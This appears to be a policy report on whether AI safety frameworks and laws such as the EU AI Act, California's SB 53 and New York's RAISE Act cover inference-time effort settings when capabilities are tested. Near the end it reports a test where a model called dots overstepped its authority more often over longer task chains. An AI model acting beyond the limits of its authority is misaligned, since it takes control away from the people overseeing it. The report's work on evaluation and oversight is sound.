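Testing a model for dangerous capabilities at its strongest public setting gives only a minimum estimate of what it can do. An attacker with API access can write software that runs the model thousands of times, and someone who steals the weights can also retrain them. OpenAI therefore calls its capability results a lower bound, which better prompts, longer runs or further fine-tuning might exceed. Sometimes the setting hardly matters because the test is too easy. For example, Astra got a full score on ExploitBench at the lowest effort level OpenAI tried, though OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data.

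### The companies' own rules

The large developers have published frameworks that describe how they test for severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most explicit about settings. Under it, capability tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings. The treatment of GPT-5's pro setting four months later fits poorly with this standard. OpenAI could reply that its proxies were good enough, but it published no comparison to support this.

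The same framework calls for evaluating every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, if they mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A new `max` level or a pro mode could count as such a feature.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be clearer about when a model had to be reassessed. Under version 2, the company had to reassess a model if it was notably more capable in automated tests, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second condition allowed for the same weights becoming more useful as people learned to get more out of them. Testers also had to consider the resources of a realistic attacker, including expert prompting and software built around the model. Version 3, from February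 2026, relies more on Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every few months.

Anthropic bases much of the argument in its recent cards on comparisons between models. It judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 partly on the basis that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low risk. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier either, but Anthropic still tested its overall risk and found the alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

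Comparisons like these save work, but they depend on both models' settings. If Anthropic later gave Opus 5 a stronger setting, Fable 5 might no longer be the more capable model, even though neither model's weights had changed. Anthropic would then have to repeat the comparison or make the argument another way.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before a frontier model's first external release. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Because this second requirement depends on what the model can do, a new mode could trigger it even if the weights haven't changed.

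### What the law counts as a model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many kinds of system. It distinguishes a model from a system, which also has other parts such as a user interface. The Act does not mention effort levels.

The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). This total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not the computation used to answer customers. If a developer runs a model at `max` to produce training examples for its successor, that computation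 counts towards the successor's total.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and may consider its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. A higher effort setting could therefore affect this decision indirectly by raising the model's benchmark scores.

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. It considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and includes anything the same provider does with the model afterwards, even after release. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A company that builds its own pro mode by running someone else's model 64 times per question uses no training compute, so it stays below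 that threshold.

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security treats inference-time compute as a source of risk. Signatories have to elicit a model's capabilities with the best current methods, including adapting the amount of inference-time compute. They must also update the report they send to the EU's AI Office if a material change undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. One example the Code gives is a change in the model's capabilities through increased inference-time compute. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

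California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which they may do in a system card. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies.

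New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely, with the same training threshold and a similar duty to report on new and substantially modified models.

| Text | What defines the model | What triggers new duties | Inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | range of tasks, with thresholds for training compute | a new pre-training run, or a large modification by another company | not in the thresholds, but can affect measured capabilities |
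| EU Code of Practice | same as the Act | a material change that undermines the risk assessment | named as a possible cause |
| California's SB 53 | broad training and more than 10²⁶ operations | a new or substantially modified model | not counted |
| New York's RAISE Act | nearly the same as California | nearly the same as California | not counted |

Lawmakers could not fix the omission by adding inference-time compute to the training total. A model uses roughly two operations per active weight for each token. With a trillion active weights, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes about:

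2 × 10¹² × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Reaching 10²⁶ would take 500 million such answers. A single `max` answer therefore uses negligible compute compared with the training run, even though it may solve a problem that a short answer can't. A rule meant to cover effort settings has to refer to capabilities or to the compute available per task.

The training thresholds can also place a weaker model under stricter rules than a stronger one. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might, at `max`, outperform a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at its highest setting. California's law would still cover only the second model.

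### A "max" level added six months later

Suppose a developer releases a model in January with low, medium and high effort levels. Its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, so all the laws apply, assuming New York's is in force. On an internal hacking test, the model scores 30% at high effort, below the 40% at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards. In July the developer adds a `max` level that uses the same weights, and the model scores 45% at that level.

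Under the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines, this is still the January model, so the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new one. But the developer must keep evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks after release, and it can't rely on January's results for this if they no longer describe what customers can do with the model.

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice has a more definite obligation. The added compute has materially changed the model's capabilities and undermined the earlier assessment, and the developer made the change on purpose, so the developer should complete a new assessment and update its report before July's release. The report goes to the AI Office, so the public may never see it.

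In California the answer depends on what "substantially modified" means. The developer could argue that the law defines a frontier model by its training, and that this one has had no further training. A critic could answer that the law exists to inform the public about catastrophic risks, and that crossing the company's own risk threshold is substantial by that standard. Both readings are plausible, and in practice much depends on the developer's framework. If the framework defines substantial modification by new weights, the developer can release `max` without a new transparency report, but if it uses capabilities instead, the developer must publish one. New York's law has the same ambiguity.

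Even if the developer publishes no new report, California prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might break that rule if it kept telling customers in August that its model was below the 40% threshold.

OpenAI's framework would probably require a new assessment, since `max` is a new feature that makes the old capability report inapplicable. Google's would too, because performance increased. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the six-month rule might have required one anyway. Under version 3, the change should appear in a Risk Report, though possibly after customers have access.

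Most of these rules require a new assessment only if capabilities have changed materially, but the developer can't know whether they have until it tests the new effort level. If it assumes that `max` is a minor convenience and skips the tests, it will miss any material change. To work, a rule has to require at least a short capability test whenever the maximum effort level goes up, and a full assessment if the short test shows a large gain.

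The case also assumes that the weights stay the same, which is less common than it sounds. A new label does little on a model that hasn't learned to respond to it, so a developer that adds `max` will often fine-tune the model first. This would strengthen the argument that the model is "substantially modified" in California, although the extra training might be tiny. The weights can stay the same if the developer raises a token limit, adds a pro mode, or releases a level that it trained from the start and held back. In the last situation, the developer could have tested `max` in January, which would have been the simplest solution.

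### How many settings to document

The best argument for documenting every setting is that people use the results to decide about particular settings. A school that runs a model at low effort learns little from a jailbreak rate measured at `max`. The card also needs to record how the developer ran each test so that outsiders can notice mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the effort level for one of Fable 5's results. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original test.

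However, the number of settings has no natural limit, and human trials and expert attacks are far too slow to repeat for each of the 36 GPT-5.6 combinations. Long lists of nearly identical results could also make the few that matter hard to find.

A common-sense approach is to test the lowest level, the default and the highest. The three GPT-5.6 models would then need nine sets of tests, with each model tested at the lowest level in standard mode, at medium in standard mode and at `max` in pro mode. If a risk is small at all three settings, it is probably small at the levels in between.

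Testing only the extremes works when the result rises or falls steadily with effort, but it fails when the worst result is somewhere in the middle. For example, the attack that required the correct answer multiplied by seven worked best at a moderate amount of reasoning, so tests at the extremes would have missed the most vulnerable setting. Testing the default as well would catch the problem only if the default happened to be close to that setting.

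Testing a model at every effort level can also miss problems that depend on something else, such as how many tasks it does in a row. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority kept changing. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of samples flagged for moderate overreach rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. In a separate test of whether dots adapted when permissions changed partway through a task, pass rates varied only from 92.2% to 93.3% across different reasoning budgets.

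A third weakness is that the endpoints can change. The highest level can rise, as it does in July in the example, and a company can change the default overnight, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Results for "the default" then describe a setting that most users no longer use. Where outsiders can build their own multi-agent software, there is no highest setting to test, so the developer has to choose a budget and state it.

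Developers could address the first two problems by screening every effort level and mode with a short automated version of each test, using tasks of different lengths. They would then run the full tests at the lowest, default and highest settings, plus any setting that stood out in the screening. If the short tests hypothetically took 2% of the resources of the full ones, screening all 36 GPT-5.6 combinations would take less than one full set of tests. The screening would probably miss rare failures. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, there is only about a 2% chance that it will happen in 200 screening runs at a given setting.
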